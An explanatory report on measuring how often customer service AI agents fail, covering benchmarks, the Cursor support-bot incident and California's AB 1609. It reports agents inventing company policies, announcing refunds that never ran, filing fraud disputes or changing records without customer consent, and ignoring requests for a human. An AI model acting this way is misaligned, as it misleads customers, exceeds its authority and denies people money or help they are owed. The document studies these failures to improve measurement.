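# Measuring the Real-World Failure Rates of Customer Service AI Agents

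## What customer service agents do and why benchmark scores are not failure rates

A customer service agent, or AI agent, is a system built on a language model (a program that produces text in reply to text) that answers a company's customers and may act for the company, for example by issuing a refund. Shops, airlines, banks and phone companies use these agents in chat and over the telephone, and the agent often controls whether a customer reaches human staff. An agent can fail by stating a rule the company does not have (a fabricated policy), refusing a refund the company owed (a wrongful refund denial), or keeping a case that should have gone to human staff (an escalation failure). A failure rate is the number of failures of one specified kind divided by the number of occasions on which that failure could have happened.

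The most precise numbers available come from laboratory benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with fixed scoring. These numbers are recent and easy to quote, but they do not measure the failure rate of any live service. This section explains why by describing what an agent does with a request and how a benchmark grades it.

### One refund request, step by step

Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The language model receives the message along with the company's standing instructions. It also needs the returns policy, which the agent often has to find by searching a separate store of documents. The search can return the wrong document, or the right one too early. Sierra sells customer service agents and also publishes benchmarks for them. Its write-up *τ-knowledge* describes the weakest models as searching once at the start and then relying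 on those results, even when the customer later adds a fact that makes a different rule apply.

Next the agent looks up the order, and it may find the wrong one or misread the delivery date. The model then uses the rule and the order record to decide whether the company owes the refund. Unless the company has built a separate eligibility check, the model makes this judgement by generating text, and many wrongful refund denials would arise here. If the model decides the refund is owed, it writes a call to a tool, meaning a function in the company's software, and fills in the order number, the item and the card to credit, any of which can be wrong. The agent can also do too much. Sierra gives the example of a model that correctly orders a replacement card and then files a fraud dispute without the customer's permission.

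The agent then writes its reply, which is a separate output from the refund. *How to Evaluate Production AI Agents*, a post by Banerjee on Salesforce's engineering blog, describes a false success, in which the agent announces a refund although the refund tool never ran and the invoice is still open. One run of an agent can make this error while another run, with the same code and instructions, does not. The reply can also give the customer a fabricated policy. At any point before replying, the agent can pass the case to human staff, usually through another tool call, but it may do so late, leave out details the staff need, or not do it at all.

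Company staff write both the questions that an older scripted chatbot can recognise and the answers it can give. Such a chatbot can misread a question, trap a customer in a menu or repeat an outdated answer, but it cannot make up a returns rule. A language-model agent is not limited to a script, so it copes far better with unexpected wording but can also invent a rule. Evidence about one kind is therefore of little use for judging the other, yet the word "chatbot" covers both. A 2021 survey about "chatbots", for example, is almost entirely about scripted ones. Some live services also combine the two, using a language model for the conversation and a fixed script for the refund, which makes it even harder to sort old evidence from new.

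### How the benchmarks work

*τ-bench*, by Yao, Shinn and colleagues at Sierra (2024), is the standard laboratory test. It sets up two imaginary companies, a shop and an airline. Each has a database (the shop's holds 500 customers and 1,000 orders), a written policy and a set of tools, including one that transfers the customer to human staff. A second language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent cannot see. One customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only the return or the exchanges are possible, the customer wants whichever saves more money, and wants to know how much each would save. The researchers worded every instruction so that the policy allows exactly one correct outcome. When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the database matches the correct final state and whether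 the agent's replies contained the required facts. The attempt passes only if both conditions are met.

Grading by the final state of the database exposes a false success immediately and needs no human judge. But Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can process a return without the confirmation that the policy requires and still pass. This method can also miss fabricated policies, because when the correct outcome is a refusal, an agent that refuses for an invented reason leaves the database in the same state as one that cites the real rule.

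In *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) added a telecom company whose simulated customers operate their own phones, so the agent has to talk them through steps such as turning off airplane mode. Success fell by around 20 points compared with runs in which the agent controlled everything itself. They also found that the simulated customers had an error rate of 40% in the retail tasks and 16% in telecom, with critical error rates of 12% and 6%.

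Yao and colleagues also introduced a measure of consistency called pass^k, which is the chance that k independent attempts at the same task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. If an agent succeeds in c out of n attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each attempt has a 0.9^8, or about 43%, chance of succeeding eight times in a row.

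That figure holds only if every task has the same 90% chance. If the agent always passes nine tasks in ten and always fails the other one, its average and its pass^8 are both 90%. Real results lie in between. In 2024 the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, passed 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt and just under 25% on all eight attempts. If every task had been equally likely to succeed, the second figure would have been about 2%, so the failures must have clustered on particular tasks. If live agents behave in the same way, a customer with a kind of request the agent usually fails gains little by trying again.

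Scores have risen steeply since then. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) adapted the benchmark to Japanese and also tested eleven recent models on the English tasks. The testing firm Artificial Analysis keeps a telecom leaderboard, the *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*. Its *τ³-Banking Benchmark* covers a newer domain from Sierra, in which the agent must find the relevant rules among 698 documents.

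| Domain | Best score at first publication | Best score in late 2026 | Source of the late-2026 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 35% (2024) | 87% | Yano and colleagues |
| Retail | 61% (2024) | 89% | Yano and colleagues |
| Telecom | 49% (2025) | 99% | Artificial Analysis |
| Banking | 25.5% (March 2026) | 51% | Artificial Analysis |

The airline and retail tasks have changed somewhat since 2024, so only the rough size of the rise in their scores is meaningful. The spread within the last year is more informative, because the best models fail 1% of the time in one simulated company and half the time in another.

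Faulty tests cause some of the remaining failures. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a leaderboard page, reports known faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. In the revised version, Yano and colleagues still found about 10% of airline and retail tasks invalid, for instance because the customer's instruction does not specify which of several payment cards to use. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed 95% of the 41 sound airline tasks they compared and 28% of the six faulty ones, so about two thirds of its failures came from those six. The standard scoring also inflates weak models' scores by discarding attempts in which the model persistently returns nothing or a malformed tool call. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, ended half of its airline attempts with an empty response and still scored 93%. When Yano and colleagues counted such attempts as failures, it scored 29%.

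### A test of voice agents

*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, May 2026) assessed agents' conduct during the conversation as well as the final database. The researchers, from the software company ServiceNow, had a simulated caller with a synthetic voice speak to 12 voice agents. Each agent went through 213 scenarios five times, for 1,065 conversations. The researchers used automatic checks to find and re-run conversations in which the caller strayed from its script. They had to do this in 12% of trials on the four systems for which they report the figure. An LLM judge, a language model that labels conversations as correct or failed, then compared what each agent did with its instructions. On this measure, the judge agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

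The judge flagged 61% of conversations for at least one policy violation. Common violations were changing a record without the caller's explicit authorisation and fabricating a policy. The figure covers both a missed confirmation that did the caller no harm and an invented rule that lost the caller a refund. Only one of the three domains, an airline, is customer service in the usual sense. The others are a personnel desk in healthcare and an IT help desk.

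Bogavelli and colleagues also warn against ranking systems by this figure, because an agent that stalls early has fewer chances to break a rule. The figure ranged from 28% to 88% across systems. One system built on Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 broke a rule in 48% of all its conversations but in 63% of those it completed. Agents that process speech directly, without first turning it into text, had more violations on average (78% versus 53%), but they also finished more conversations, so the researchers decline to conclude that they follow instructions less well.

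### Why the scores do not carry over

The largest difference between benchmarks and live service is probably the mix of requests. Test designers need hard tasks because easy ones no longer separate the models. Banerjee reports that leading models scored nearly perfectly on early versions of Salesforce's own benchmark, so the team made it harder, and the strongest model then scored 96% on the easy tasks and 66% on the hard ones. Live requests aren't selected for difficulty. An agent that fails 1% of simple requests and half of hard ones will fail about 6% of the time if one request in ten is hard, and about 25% of the time if half are. A hard benchmark therefore overstates the failure rate where most requests are simple. A benchmark can also understate the failure rate, since every tau-bench task has one correct outcome under a clear policy, which real disputes often lack.

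Real customers also behave differently from simulated ones. A simulated customer keeps pursuing its goal, but a person may give up halfway through a valid claim and lose the refund. That leaves no faulty entry in the database, so the benchmark understates failure. Real customers who push back can raise or lower the failure rate. An alert customer catches mistakes that a simulated one lets through (in one tau-bench conversation, the simulated customer accepted the wrong lamp without checking its features), but a stubborn customer may talk the agent into a refund that the policy forbids. The simulated customer's own errors can also count against the agent, which overstates failure. Bogavelli and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes simulated callers are a fair stand-in for real ones, and that their simulated caller does not systematically interrupt.

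A benchmark's policy document is correct by definition, but a company's may lag behind the actual rule. An agent that follows the outdated text will then refuse a valid refund, and a test built on the same document would count that refusal as a success. Such tests therefore tend to understate failure. Sierra describes real knowledge bases as messy and constantly evolving, and a fixed set of test documents can capture that only partly.

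A score also applies only to one model with one set of instructions on one date. After launch, companies replace models, rewrite instructions and connect new tools, and each change can raise or lower the failure rate. A company also may not use the model at the top of a leaderboard. In EVA-Bench, the three most accurate of the systems that chain speech recognition, a language model and a synthetic voice took more than five seconds on average to respond when they used a tool. A company might well prefer a faster and less accurate agent, in which case the best published score understates the failure rate of its service.

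Benchmarks mostly test agents without safeguards, and so overstate the errors that reach customers. A company can cap the refunds an agent may issue, send large ones to human staff for approval, or have a second model check each action before it runs. In *No Action Without a NOD*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) combined explicit tracking of each task with a second model that checks consequential actions, and more than halved policy violations by small models on tau2-bench's retail and airline tasks. But safeguards can also cause failures, for example by blocking a refund that the customer should have received. Letting the second model block actions outright, as well as send them back for revision, reduced task success in seven of the twelve pairings of model and domain.

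Correcting a benchmark score for all these biases requires field evidence of how large each one is in the service concerned. Company records contain the actual conversations and refunds, though the company decides what to count and what to publish. Complaint data show which failures made customers angry enough to report them to a regulator or consumer body. In an audit study, outsiders put prepared questions to a live agent and score its answers. Legal cases can establish in detail what an agent told one customer and what the company owed as a result. Incident databases collect public reports of harm or near-harm involving AI, mostly from the news.

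## Fabricated policies and wrongful refund denials

Before counting failures in any of these sources, someone has to decide which replies and decisions were failures. Fabricated policies and wrongful refund denials often occur in the same conversation, but they are different errors, and establishing each one requires different evidence.

A fabricated policy is a false statement about a company's rules. A reviewer can identify one by comparing the rule the agent stated with the company's rules on that date, without checking the customer's order or the condition of the goods. If the company publishes its terms, an outsider can often do the same.

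To judge whether a refund denial was wrongful, a reviewer needs the company's rule, the facts of the case and the customer's legal rights, which can exceed the company's terms. The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, for example, gives a buyer 30 days to reject most faulty goods, and a shop cannot use its own terms to shorten that period. If a UK shop's agent accurately cited a 14-day returns rule to refuse a refund on day 20 for a kettle that arrived cracked, the denial would still be wrongful.

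Establishing the facts is often the hardest part of checking a refund denial. Determining whether a kettle arrived cracked or the customer dropped it may require a photograph or a courier's report, and sometimes neither exists. Without such evidence, nobody can establish the ground truth, meaning the correct decision as determined independently of what the agent said. Careful evaluators count these cases separately from correct denials.

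Fabricated policies and wrongful refund denials can each occur without the other. Suppose a customer has an undamaged kettle they don't want, and the shop's only refund rule is that it refunds any item within 30 days of delivery.

| What the agent does | Fabricated policy? | Wrongful denial? |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses on day 10 because "sale items are final" | Yes | Yes |
| Refuses on day 10 after misreading the delivery date | No | Yes |
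| Refuses on day 45 because "sale items are final" | Yes | No |
| Grants the refund on day 10, but adds that customers get only one a year | Yes | No |

The invented yearly limit does no damage that day. It may stop the customer from claiming when the next item breaks.

### Hard cases

Real conversations are often less clear than these, and how a reviewer classifies the unclear ones can change a failure rate substantially.

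Suppose the shop cut its returns window from 60 days to 30 in March, and in April the agent still offers 60. This meets the definition of a fabricated policy because the company no longer has that rule, and the fact that it once did doesn't help a customer who relies on it. Recording the cause separately is useful because updating a document will fix this error but won't stop a model from inventing rules. The correct answer also depends on the date of purchase. If the shop still honours the 60-day window for things bought in February, an agent that applies the new rule to those purchases will wrongly deny refunds.

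An agent can also mislead a customer without saying anything false. For example, a customer asks whether opened headphones can be returned, and the agent replies that the shop accepts returns within 30 days, without mentioning that it excludes opened headphones. A workable test for a fabricated policy is whether the reply would make a reasonable customer who asked that question believe in a rule the company does not have. The headphones reply meets this test because the customer would believe that opened headphones can be returned. A reply that answered the question correctly but left out who pays the postage would be incomplete, and a reviewer could count it under a separate heading. Counting every incomplete answer as a fabricated policy would make the category useless, because nearly every answer leaves something out.

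A customer's anger does not show that a refund was wrongly denied. Someone who tries to return a kettle on day 45 may feel cheated, but the refusal is correct if neither the shop's terms nor the law entitles them to a refund. Wrongful denials that customers don't dispute are probably a bigger problem for measurement, because a customer who does not know their rights may accept the refusal politely and even rate the conversation highly.

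An agent also makes an error when it grants a refund the company did not owe, but the company bears the cost. These errors should be counted separately from wrongful denials. If a company reports only a combined error rate, it can make its agent stricter and shift losses to customers without changing the total. The company may also have to honour a refund that its agent wrongly promised, as in the Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada*.

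Wrongful denials are most likely to go uncounted when the agent talks the customer out of applying. For example, the agent writes that there is no point in filing a claim for a cracked kettle, and the customer leaves. The company's system then holds a conversation but no refund request, and so no denial. If the customer was entitled to the money, the effect is the same as a formal refusal, so the definition of a refusal should include any reply that a reasonable customer would take as a final no. Reviewers then have to search the conversations as well as the refund decisions, and the conversations may lack the facts needed to judge the claim, because nobody opened one or asked for a photograph.

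The company's rule may also be unlawful. In the UK, for example, a shop cannot lawfully apply a flat ban on refunds for sale items to faulty goods. An agent that follows such a ban fabricates nothing, but it wrongly denies customers money they are legally owed. The fault lies with the company, so a better model would not fix it, and reviewers who use the same rulebook will not catch it. A company choosing between two agents could reasonably leave these cases out of the failure rate, but a regulator measuring how often customers lose money would need to include them.

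### The Cursor case

One of the best-known fabricated policies concerned logins. In April 2025, some users of Cursor, an AI coding assistant sold by the start-up Anysphere, found that it was logging them out when they switched between devices. One of them asked customer support about it and received an email signed "Sam". The email, quoted by eWeek, described "one device per subscription as a core security feature". It also called the logouts "expected behavior" under a new login policy, according to Goldman's (2025) Fortune article, *A customer support AI went rogue*. "Sam" was an AI agent, and Cursor had no such policy. *Cursor AI tech support bot fooled a user*, a dev.ua article that draws on one in Ars Technica, reports that the user did not realise an AI had written the email.

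The user described the exchange on Reddit and on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and the company replied on Reddit about three hours later. In a statement reproduced in NDTV's *AI Gone Wild*, co-founder Michael Truell wrote, "We have no such policy," and called the email "an incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot". Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* includes a longer extract, quoted from the technology site The Register, in which Truell told users they were free to run Cursor on several machines. He added that the company was investigating whether a recent change to improve the security of login sessions had caused the problem. Truell apologised again on Hacker News.

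Few fabricated policies are this easy to confirm. A founder publicly denied the rule within hours, so nobody has to infer from old documents whether the company had it. Truell's account also suggests that the agent made up the rule to explain real logouts, which may well have come from a software fault. A false explanation can do more harm than no answer, because customers who mistake a fault for a policy have little reason to report it.

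The amount of harm is much less certain. Goldman's article opens with "a wave of cancellations" but later mentions only reports of users cancelling. eWeek reports that some users threatened to cancel. The title of *Incident 1039* in the AI Incident Database also lists subscription cancellations as a result. These accounts are not independent, since they all seem to draw on the same few discussion threads. Cursor did not answer Fortune's request for comment, and nobody appears to have published a count of the cancellations. It is also unclear how many customers received the false answer or how many emails the agent handled that week, so the case cannot be used to calculate a failure rate.

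The real rule may also have been less settled than Truell's statement suggests. In the Cursor forum thread *macOs with virtualized Fedora*, a user called v-machine later asked about the policy on moving between two machines with one account. One reply was that the customer could install Cursor on both but should use the account on only one machine at a time. Another was that a single account would work on multiple computers. If the stricter reply was company policy by then, an agent that gave the same advice would have been right, even though "Sam" had been wrong to announce a similar limit earlier. A reviewer therefore has to know who can speak for the company and when the rule took effect.

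### A handling contract for each question

Judging the Cursor email meant checking it against one rule. A refund request often involves several rules, and a reviewer can misjudge what they require together. *Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu et al., 2026) addresses this problem with COPAL, an automatic test built by researchers at Fudan University and the Chinese company Meituan. For each question, COPAL specifies in advance what the reply must contain and what it must avoid, which the researchers call a handling contract. An LLM judge then checks the reply against the contract, so it does not have to interpret the whole rulebook.

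For a question q, let R_q be the set of required items, F_q the set of forbidden items, and H_q the set of items the judge finds in the agent's reply. The error for that question is

e_q = 1 if R_q ⊈ H_q or F_q ∩ H_q ≠ ∅, and e_q = 0 otherwise.

In words, the reply counts as an error if any required item is missing or any forbidden item is present. The error rate over a set Q of questions is the average of these values:

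Err = (1/|Q|) × Σ e_q,

where |Q| is the number of questions.

Liu and colleagues describe one failure in which an agent went ahead with a refund at the request of a passenger's spouse, when it should have carried out a check specific to the passenger and sent the case to staff. In a similar case, a customer might ask an airline to refund his wife's cancelled flight to his card, and also ask how long refunds take. A contract for this case might let the agent tell anyone the usual refund time, but require the passenger's own confirmation before any refund and have human staff handle requests from third parties.

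- **Must contain (R_q):** the usual refund time, a request for the wife's confirmation, and a transfer to human staff.
- **Must avoid (F_q):** starting the refund, and revealing details of her booking.

If the agent gives the refund time, asks for the wife's confirmation and transfers the case, the reply contains everything in R_q and nothing in F_q, so e_q = 0. If the agent says only that it cannot discuss another person's booking, it omits every required item and e_q = 1. If it does everything required but also starts the refund, e_q is also 1. Across three such questions, with one reply of each kind, Err would be 2/3, or 67%.

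The method catches misleading omissions well. In the headphones example, the exclusion of opened items would go on the required list, and a reply without it would count as an error. Fabricated policies are harder to catch, because nobody can list in advance every rule an agent might invent. If an agent satisfied the airline contract but added that refunds carry a $25 fee, its reply would pass unless F_q also contained a general ban on unsupported rules. The overall rate also combines replies that were too strict with those that were too lenient, although Liu and colleagues report the two kinds of error separately.

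### When several rules apply at once

To produce test questions, COPAL first breaks each rule into the condition that triggers it, the part of the reply it governs, and what it requires or forbids. It then looks for rules that one customer request could plausibly trigger together, using four patterns:

- The agent may answer one part of the request but not another.
- It may answer only after a check, such as confirming the customer's identity.
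- It may reveal some details of a record and must withhold others.
- It must stop and send the customer elsewhere, for example to human staff.

Liu and colleagues applied this to 30 invented companies in 30 industries, with 882 rules in total, and selected 900 questions, almost all of which involved two or three rules. Nine models, all current in spring 2026, then acted as each company's agent, with the complete rules in their instructions and no tools. The models broke the contract in 33.1% of replies.

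The researchers also tested five of the models on simpler versions of each question that involved only one of its rules. Error rates on these single-rule versions ranged from 2.4% to 4.2%, compared with 15.9% to 49.3% on the full questions. In 13.6% to 43.3% of cases, depending on the model, the model answered every single-rule version correctly but still failed the full question.

The greater chance of error from having more rules explains only a small part of the gap. The average error rate on single-rule questions was 3.0%. If each rule carried an independent 3% risk of error, the error rate on three-rule questions would be about 9%, but the rate on the full questions in this comparison was 31%. Questions with three rules were no harder than questions with two, and the longest questions were barely harder than the shortest. When several rules applied but did not affect one another, the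 error rate was only 1.3%.

The difficulty seems to come from rules that limit each other within a single reply. Seven of the nine models did worst when they had to check something before answering. The error rate was highest, at 55%, on questions designed to tempt the model into answering before the check. Refund requests often require such a check, since a company may owe the money and still need proof of the requester's identity.

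COPAL, like other benchmarks, uses deliberately hard questions, so its percentages are not live failure rates. To measure the effect of this difficulty, Liu and colleagues had a language model write questions for the same companies in different ways, then tested the same two models on them. The error rate was 4% when the question-writing model was given only the plain rules, and 32% with the full method, which specifies the kind of mistake to aim for. The questions in the 4% test also involved several rules, yet the error rate was close to the 3% found on single-rule questions (though the two figures come from different sets of models). So models may fail often only when a request brings rules into conflict in an awkward way. These tests don't show how often real customers make such requests, but the researchers' audit of real conversations did find more errors where several rules applied.

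The measured error rate also depends on which model judges the replies. The main results rely on Gemini 3 Flash, which agreed with human labels on 80.5% of a sample of 200 replies. It rarely flagged a correct reply but missed 30% of the errors that people found, so the 33.1% error rate is probably too low for these questions. It missed 74% of the errors when given the full rulebook instead of the contract. Liu and colleagues also had four other models judge the replies to 300 of the questions, and the error rate ranged from 33% to 70% across the five judges. GPT-5.5, the harshest judge, caught every error in the human-labelled sample but also flagged 45% of the correct replies.

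The ranking of the tested models changed little from judge to judge, so it is more reliable than the error rates. However, GPT-5.5 had the lowest error rate in the main test, at 15.9%, and this result is somewhat suspect because GPT-5.5 also wrote the questions.

### When the agent knows the rule but lacks the facts

An agent can know the rule, apply it sensibly and still make the wrong decision because it cannot see a decisive fact. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, by Wu and Gong (2026) of the software company Atlassian, studies this problem in office email and file sharing. In one test, a user asks the agent to share with a colleague everything in a folder for new employees. The folder holds three files with harmless titles, but one, the "Team Reference Sheet", contains staffing plans and pay guidance that only managers and the personnel department may see. Nothing visible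 to the agent marks that file as restricted, so the agent shares all three.

Wu and Gong wrote 60 risky requests of this general kind and 60 harmless ones. Other risky requests involved a contact who had left the organisation, or a summary for an outside partner that drew on a confidential report the agent had read earlier. Five models attempted every request, and human reviewers checked all 600 runs. The models had no company rules in their instructions and also lacked the relevant facts, so it is not surprising that they broke a rule in 286 of the 300 risky runs (95%).

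In a second set of runs, which is more relevant to customer service, the researchers put the general rules in the instructions but still hid the facts needed to apply them, such as which file was restricted. The models broke a rule in 122 of the 300 risky runs, or 41%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 15 of its 60 runs and the much smaller GPT-5.4 nano in 51. Knowing the rules clearly helped, perhaps by making the models more cautious. Wu and Gong also told the models to get things done and not ask unnecessary questions, which they acknowledge probably raised the number of violations. An agent that is free to ask questions could find out some of the missing facts.

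To see what access to the facts would change, Wu and Gong built a checking program called Sentinel and gave it a full record of the people, the documents and their restrictions. For each action by the agent, Sentinel makes a temporary copy of the record, applies the action to the copy and tests whether the result breaks any of seven conditions. On the completed runs from the first experiment, Sentinel blocked 267 of 304 violations and raised five false alarms. In a separate experiment, it caught every violation when the record was complete, but only 52% on average after the researchers deleted half the entries at random.

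The same gap can easily arise with refunds. A returns period may run from delivery when the agent can see only the dispatch date, or the courier's damage report may sit in a system the agent cannot search. Wu and Gong counted actions the agent should not have taken, which correspond to refunds wrongly granted. They did not measure how often missing facts led an agent to refuse a legitimate request, so their percentages do not apply to wrongful denials. Whether an agent that lacks a fact tends to deny valid refunds or grant invalid ones probably depends on what the company tells it to do when it is unsure.

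A reviewer who reads only the conversation lacks the same facts the agent lacked. Suppose the agent refuses a refund for the kettle on day 35, quotes the real 30-day rule, and counts correctly from the delivery date in the order record. The refusal looks sound, but if the courier delivered the kettle a week later than the record shows, the customer was still within the 30 days. The reviewer would need the courier's records to find this out.

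## Failures to pass a customer to a human

An employee with access to the courier's records could find out in a few minutes that the kettle arrived late and approve the refund, but only if the case reaches them.

Escalation failures include cases that reach human staff too late or without the information they need, as well as those that never reach them. A transfer to staff who have no power to fix the problem belongs in the same category, since it leaves the customer no better off. The kettle claim could fail at any of five points:

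- The agent does not recognise that the case needs human staff, and keeps repeating the 30-day rule.
- The customer asks for a person, and the agent refuses or ignores the request.
- The agent agrees to a transfer, but the chat disconnects or the customer waits for an hour.
- An employee answers but receives no record of the conversation, so the customer has to start again.
- The employee has the record but no authority to correct the delivery date, and cannot reach anyone who does.

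To count these failures, a reviewer has to decide which cases need human staff. Some clearly do, because the company's own rules require a transfer or because the agent lacks a fact, tool or permission needed to resolve the case. People disagree about whether a customer's request is enough on its own. If someone types "human please" before saying what is wrong, and the question turns out to be about opening hours, a company could reasonably say that the agent should just answer it. California's legislature has decided that the request is enough. A reviewer can avoid settling this by recording unmet requests separately from cases that needed human staff. The two groups overlap only partly, since many customers who need a person probably never ask for one.

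### Why a low transfer rate can mislead

An agent can also transfer too many cases. A needless escalation is a transfer of a case that the agent could and should have finished itself. It takes up staff time and lengthens the queue for customers who do need a person.

Suppose two shops each handle 1,000 conversations, and the agent at each shop transfers 100 of them.

| | Agent transfers the case | Agent keeps the case |
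|---|---|---|
| **Case needs human staff** | Correct transfer (shop A: 90, shop B: 90) | Escalation failure (shop A: 10, shop B: 210) |
| **Case does not need human staff** | Needless escalation (shop A: 10, shop B: 10) | Agent rightly keeps the case (shop A: 890, shop B: 690) |

Both shops have a transfer rate of 10% and a containment rate (the share of conversations that end without human staff) of 90%. Yet shop A's agent kept 10% of the cases that needed human staff, and shop B's kept 70%. The transfer rate doesn't show this difference because it leaves out how many cases needed a transfer. Counting those cases takes a lot of work because someone has to review conversations that the agent kept and that look finished.

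Neither kind of error is informative alone, because a company could eliminate the failures in the top right of the table by transferring everybody, and the needless escalations by transferring nobody. Pricing may also discourage suppliers from transferring customers. According to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026), the software company Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that human staff finish. This protects buyers from paying for unfinished work, but a supplier paid this way earns nothing from a correct transfer.

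### How the outcome depends on the customer

Two customers with the same problem may not get the same result. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated customers in six fields, including customer service. It gave 20 models the same 132 customer service cases, each with a fixed policy and fixed facts. The simulated customers had different personalities, such as one that doubted itself, one that asked for reasons and one that was frustrated by refusals. For each model and case, every version of the conversation began with the same question and first reply before diverging.

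OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 95% of the cases (125) correctly with self-doubting customers and 72% (95) with customers who asked for reasons. The researchers chose this example because the gap was large. Averaged over all 20 models, the gap between the best and worst conditions was about nine percentage points.

Deng and colleagues trace important failures to the way conversations ended. Some customers left before the agent had taken a required action. Requests for reasons could also prompt the agent to transfer a case needlessly. In one case, the policy entitled the customer to have a service restored, and the agent was then supposed to close the case. Seventeen of the 20 models restored the service correctly but then transferred the customer to a manager. A real customer would probably have minded the needless transfer much less than a refusal.

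These results do not settle whether persistence helps customers. Each personality combines several traits, and a customer who asks why does not necessarily ask again. To isolate the effect of persistence, the researchers would have needed to compare a customer who accepts the first refusal with an otherwise identical one who challenges it, which they did not do. They also ran each personality only once per case. The early departures fit the worry that impatient or busy customers lose out, while the needless transfers suggest that pushing back can produce a different kind of error.

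The results are better evidence that an agent's failure rate depends on its customers. If one company's customers leave sooner than another's, the same agent may fail them more often.

A correct outcome can also leave a customer dissatisfied. Self-doubting customers had the highest average completion score, 79 out of 100, but the lowest score for having their personal needs met, 37. They wanted the agent to check a fact they were unsure of against the account or order record, but an agent could complete the case without doing so. A real customer in that position might well contact the company again.

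### A measure for each part

Each part of an escalation failure leaves different traces, so it needs its own measure.

| Part of the failure | Measure | Who could compute it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does not recognise the need | Share of cases needing human staff that the agent kept, estimated from a reviewed random sample | The company, or an auditor with access to its conversations |
| The agent refuses or ignores a request | Share of requests for human staff that end in a connection; number of times a customer has to ask | The company, or outsiders posing as customers |
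| The transfer breaks or takes too long | Time from the first request to human staff; share of customers who leave after asking and before connecting | The company; outsiders can measure only the time |
| Staff receive no record | Share of transfers in which staff ask for details the customer has already given | The company, or outsiders posing as customers |
| Staff have no power to fix the problem | Share of transferred customers who return within seven days with the same problem | The company |

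A regulator could compute any of these if it could obtain the company's logs.

The time customers wait for a human is easy to report misleadingly. Suppose 100 customers ask for a person, 60 connect after five minutes, and the other 40 give up after 20 minutes. The average wait among those who connected is five minutes, even though 40% of the requests failed. A more useful figure is the share of all requests that led to a connection within a set time, here 60% within 15 minutes. Timing should also start when the customer first asks, because starting when the agent agrees to a transfer leaves out any time the customer spent arguing with it.

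Searching for the word "human" will miss requests for a human such as "is anyone there?" or "this is useless, I want to complain". An LLM judge would probably find more of them, but someone would have to check its labels against a sample labeled by people.

When a customer asks for a human and leaves before reaching one, this suggests a failed handoff but does not prove it, because the customer may have given up or may have found the answer while waiting. A customer who leaves after booking a callback has not abandoned the request, as long as the company calls back.

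Repeat contact within seven days reveals failures that no single conversation shows. It can catch a false success, such as when a customer notices that a promised refund has not arrived, or a transfer to human staff who did not resolve the problem, which the transfer rate counts as a success. But it misses customers who give up for good, and those who move from chat to telephone unless the company links the two records. It also wrongly includes customers who return about something new, unless a reviewer checks that the problem is the same. The measured failure rate can therefore be too high or too low.

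### California's 15-minute rule

A California law, AB 1609, covers part of this failure. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 28 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its terms are confusing because "customer service agent" means a human employee, while the AI system is called a "customer service chatbot".

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), applies to businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally. During business hours, such a company must give customers a simple way to ask for human staff on every channel through which it provides customer service. It must then make a good-faith effort to do one of two things:

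- connect the customer to human staff within 15 minutes of the request, or
- give the customer a specific appointment, within one business day of the request, at which human staff will call or connect.

Once the customer has reached human staff, the company must also try to keep any single wait to 15 minutes and total waiting to an hour. The 15-minute deadline does not cover requests by email, web form or voicemail. The act exempts hospitals' communications about health care, consumer reporting agencies, and some regulated telecom and water services. It also excuses failures caused by emergencies, outages and other events outside the company's control.

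Some older descriptions of the bill give a much shorter deadline. When Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur introduced it in January, it would have required companies to connect customers to a person within five minutes, the Santa Monica Daily Press reported. The deadline was 15 minutes by April, when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) analysed the bill. The April version applied only to companies that made a chatbot available. The final act dropped that condition, so its rules on reaching human staff also cover companies whose callers get stuck in an old-fashioned telephone menu. A count of violations could therefore include failures that don't involve AI agents.

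The act covers refusal and delay but little else that would count as an escalation failure. Its deadline starts only when the customer asks for a person, so a company whose agent wrongly keeps a case does not break the act if the customer never asks. The act does not require the company to pass on a record of the conversation. The employee who answers must provide service or support but does not need the authority to approve a refund.

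A company can miss a deadline without violating the act. It meets the good-faith requirement if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to achieve compliance, so a sensible staffing plan may be enough even if it fails on a busy day. Only a public prosecutor can sue, and the penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. The act does not specify whether each unmet request is a separate violation. A thousand unmet requests could cost a company almost $10 million if counted separately, but at most $5,000 if counted together as a first violation.

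The act may well improve service, but it will not by itself produce the data needed to calculate a failure rate, because it does not require companies to log, report or publish anything about requests, waits or transfers.

### The arguments over AB 1609

District 9 of the Communications Workers of America, a trade union, sponsored the bill. In a statement quoted in the Assembly committee's analysis, the union argued that AI tools trap customers in loops of scripted responses, and that callers wait on hold and are then disconnected. It said these failures can put people's health and jobs at risk, and that wider use of such tools could displace customer service workers. The union has an obvious interest in companies employing more human staff, but its description of the loops may still be accurate.

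Much of the evidence before legislators was about customers' opinions. The Assembly committee cited an Ipsos survey in which 85% of respondents said they usually needed a human to solve their problem. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) cited a company's survey of 594 consumers, 81% of whom would rather wait at least a minute for a person than deal with an AI assistant immediately. These opinions explain the bill's appeal, but the surveys did not measure what share of requests for human staff companies refuse.

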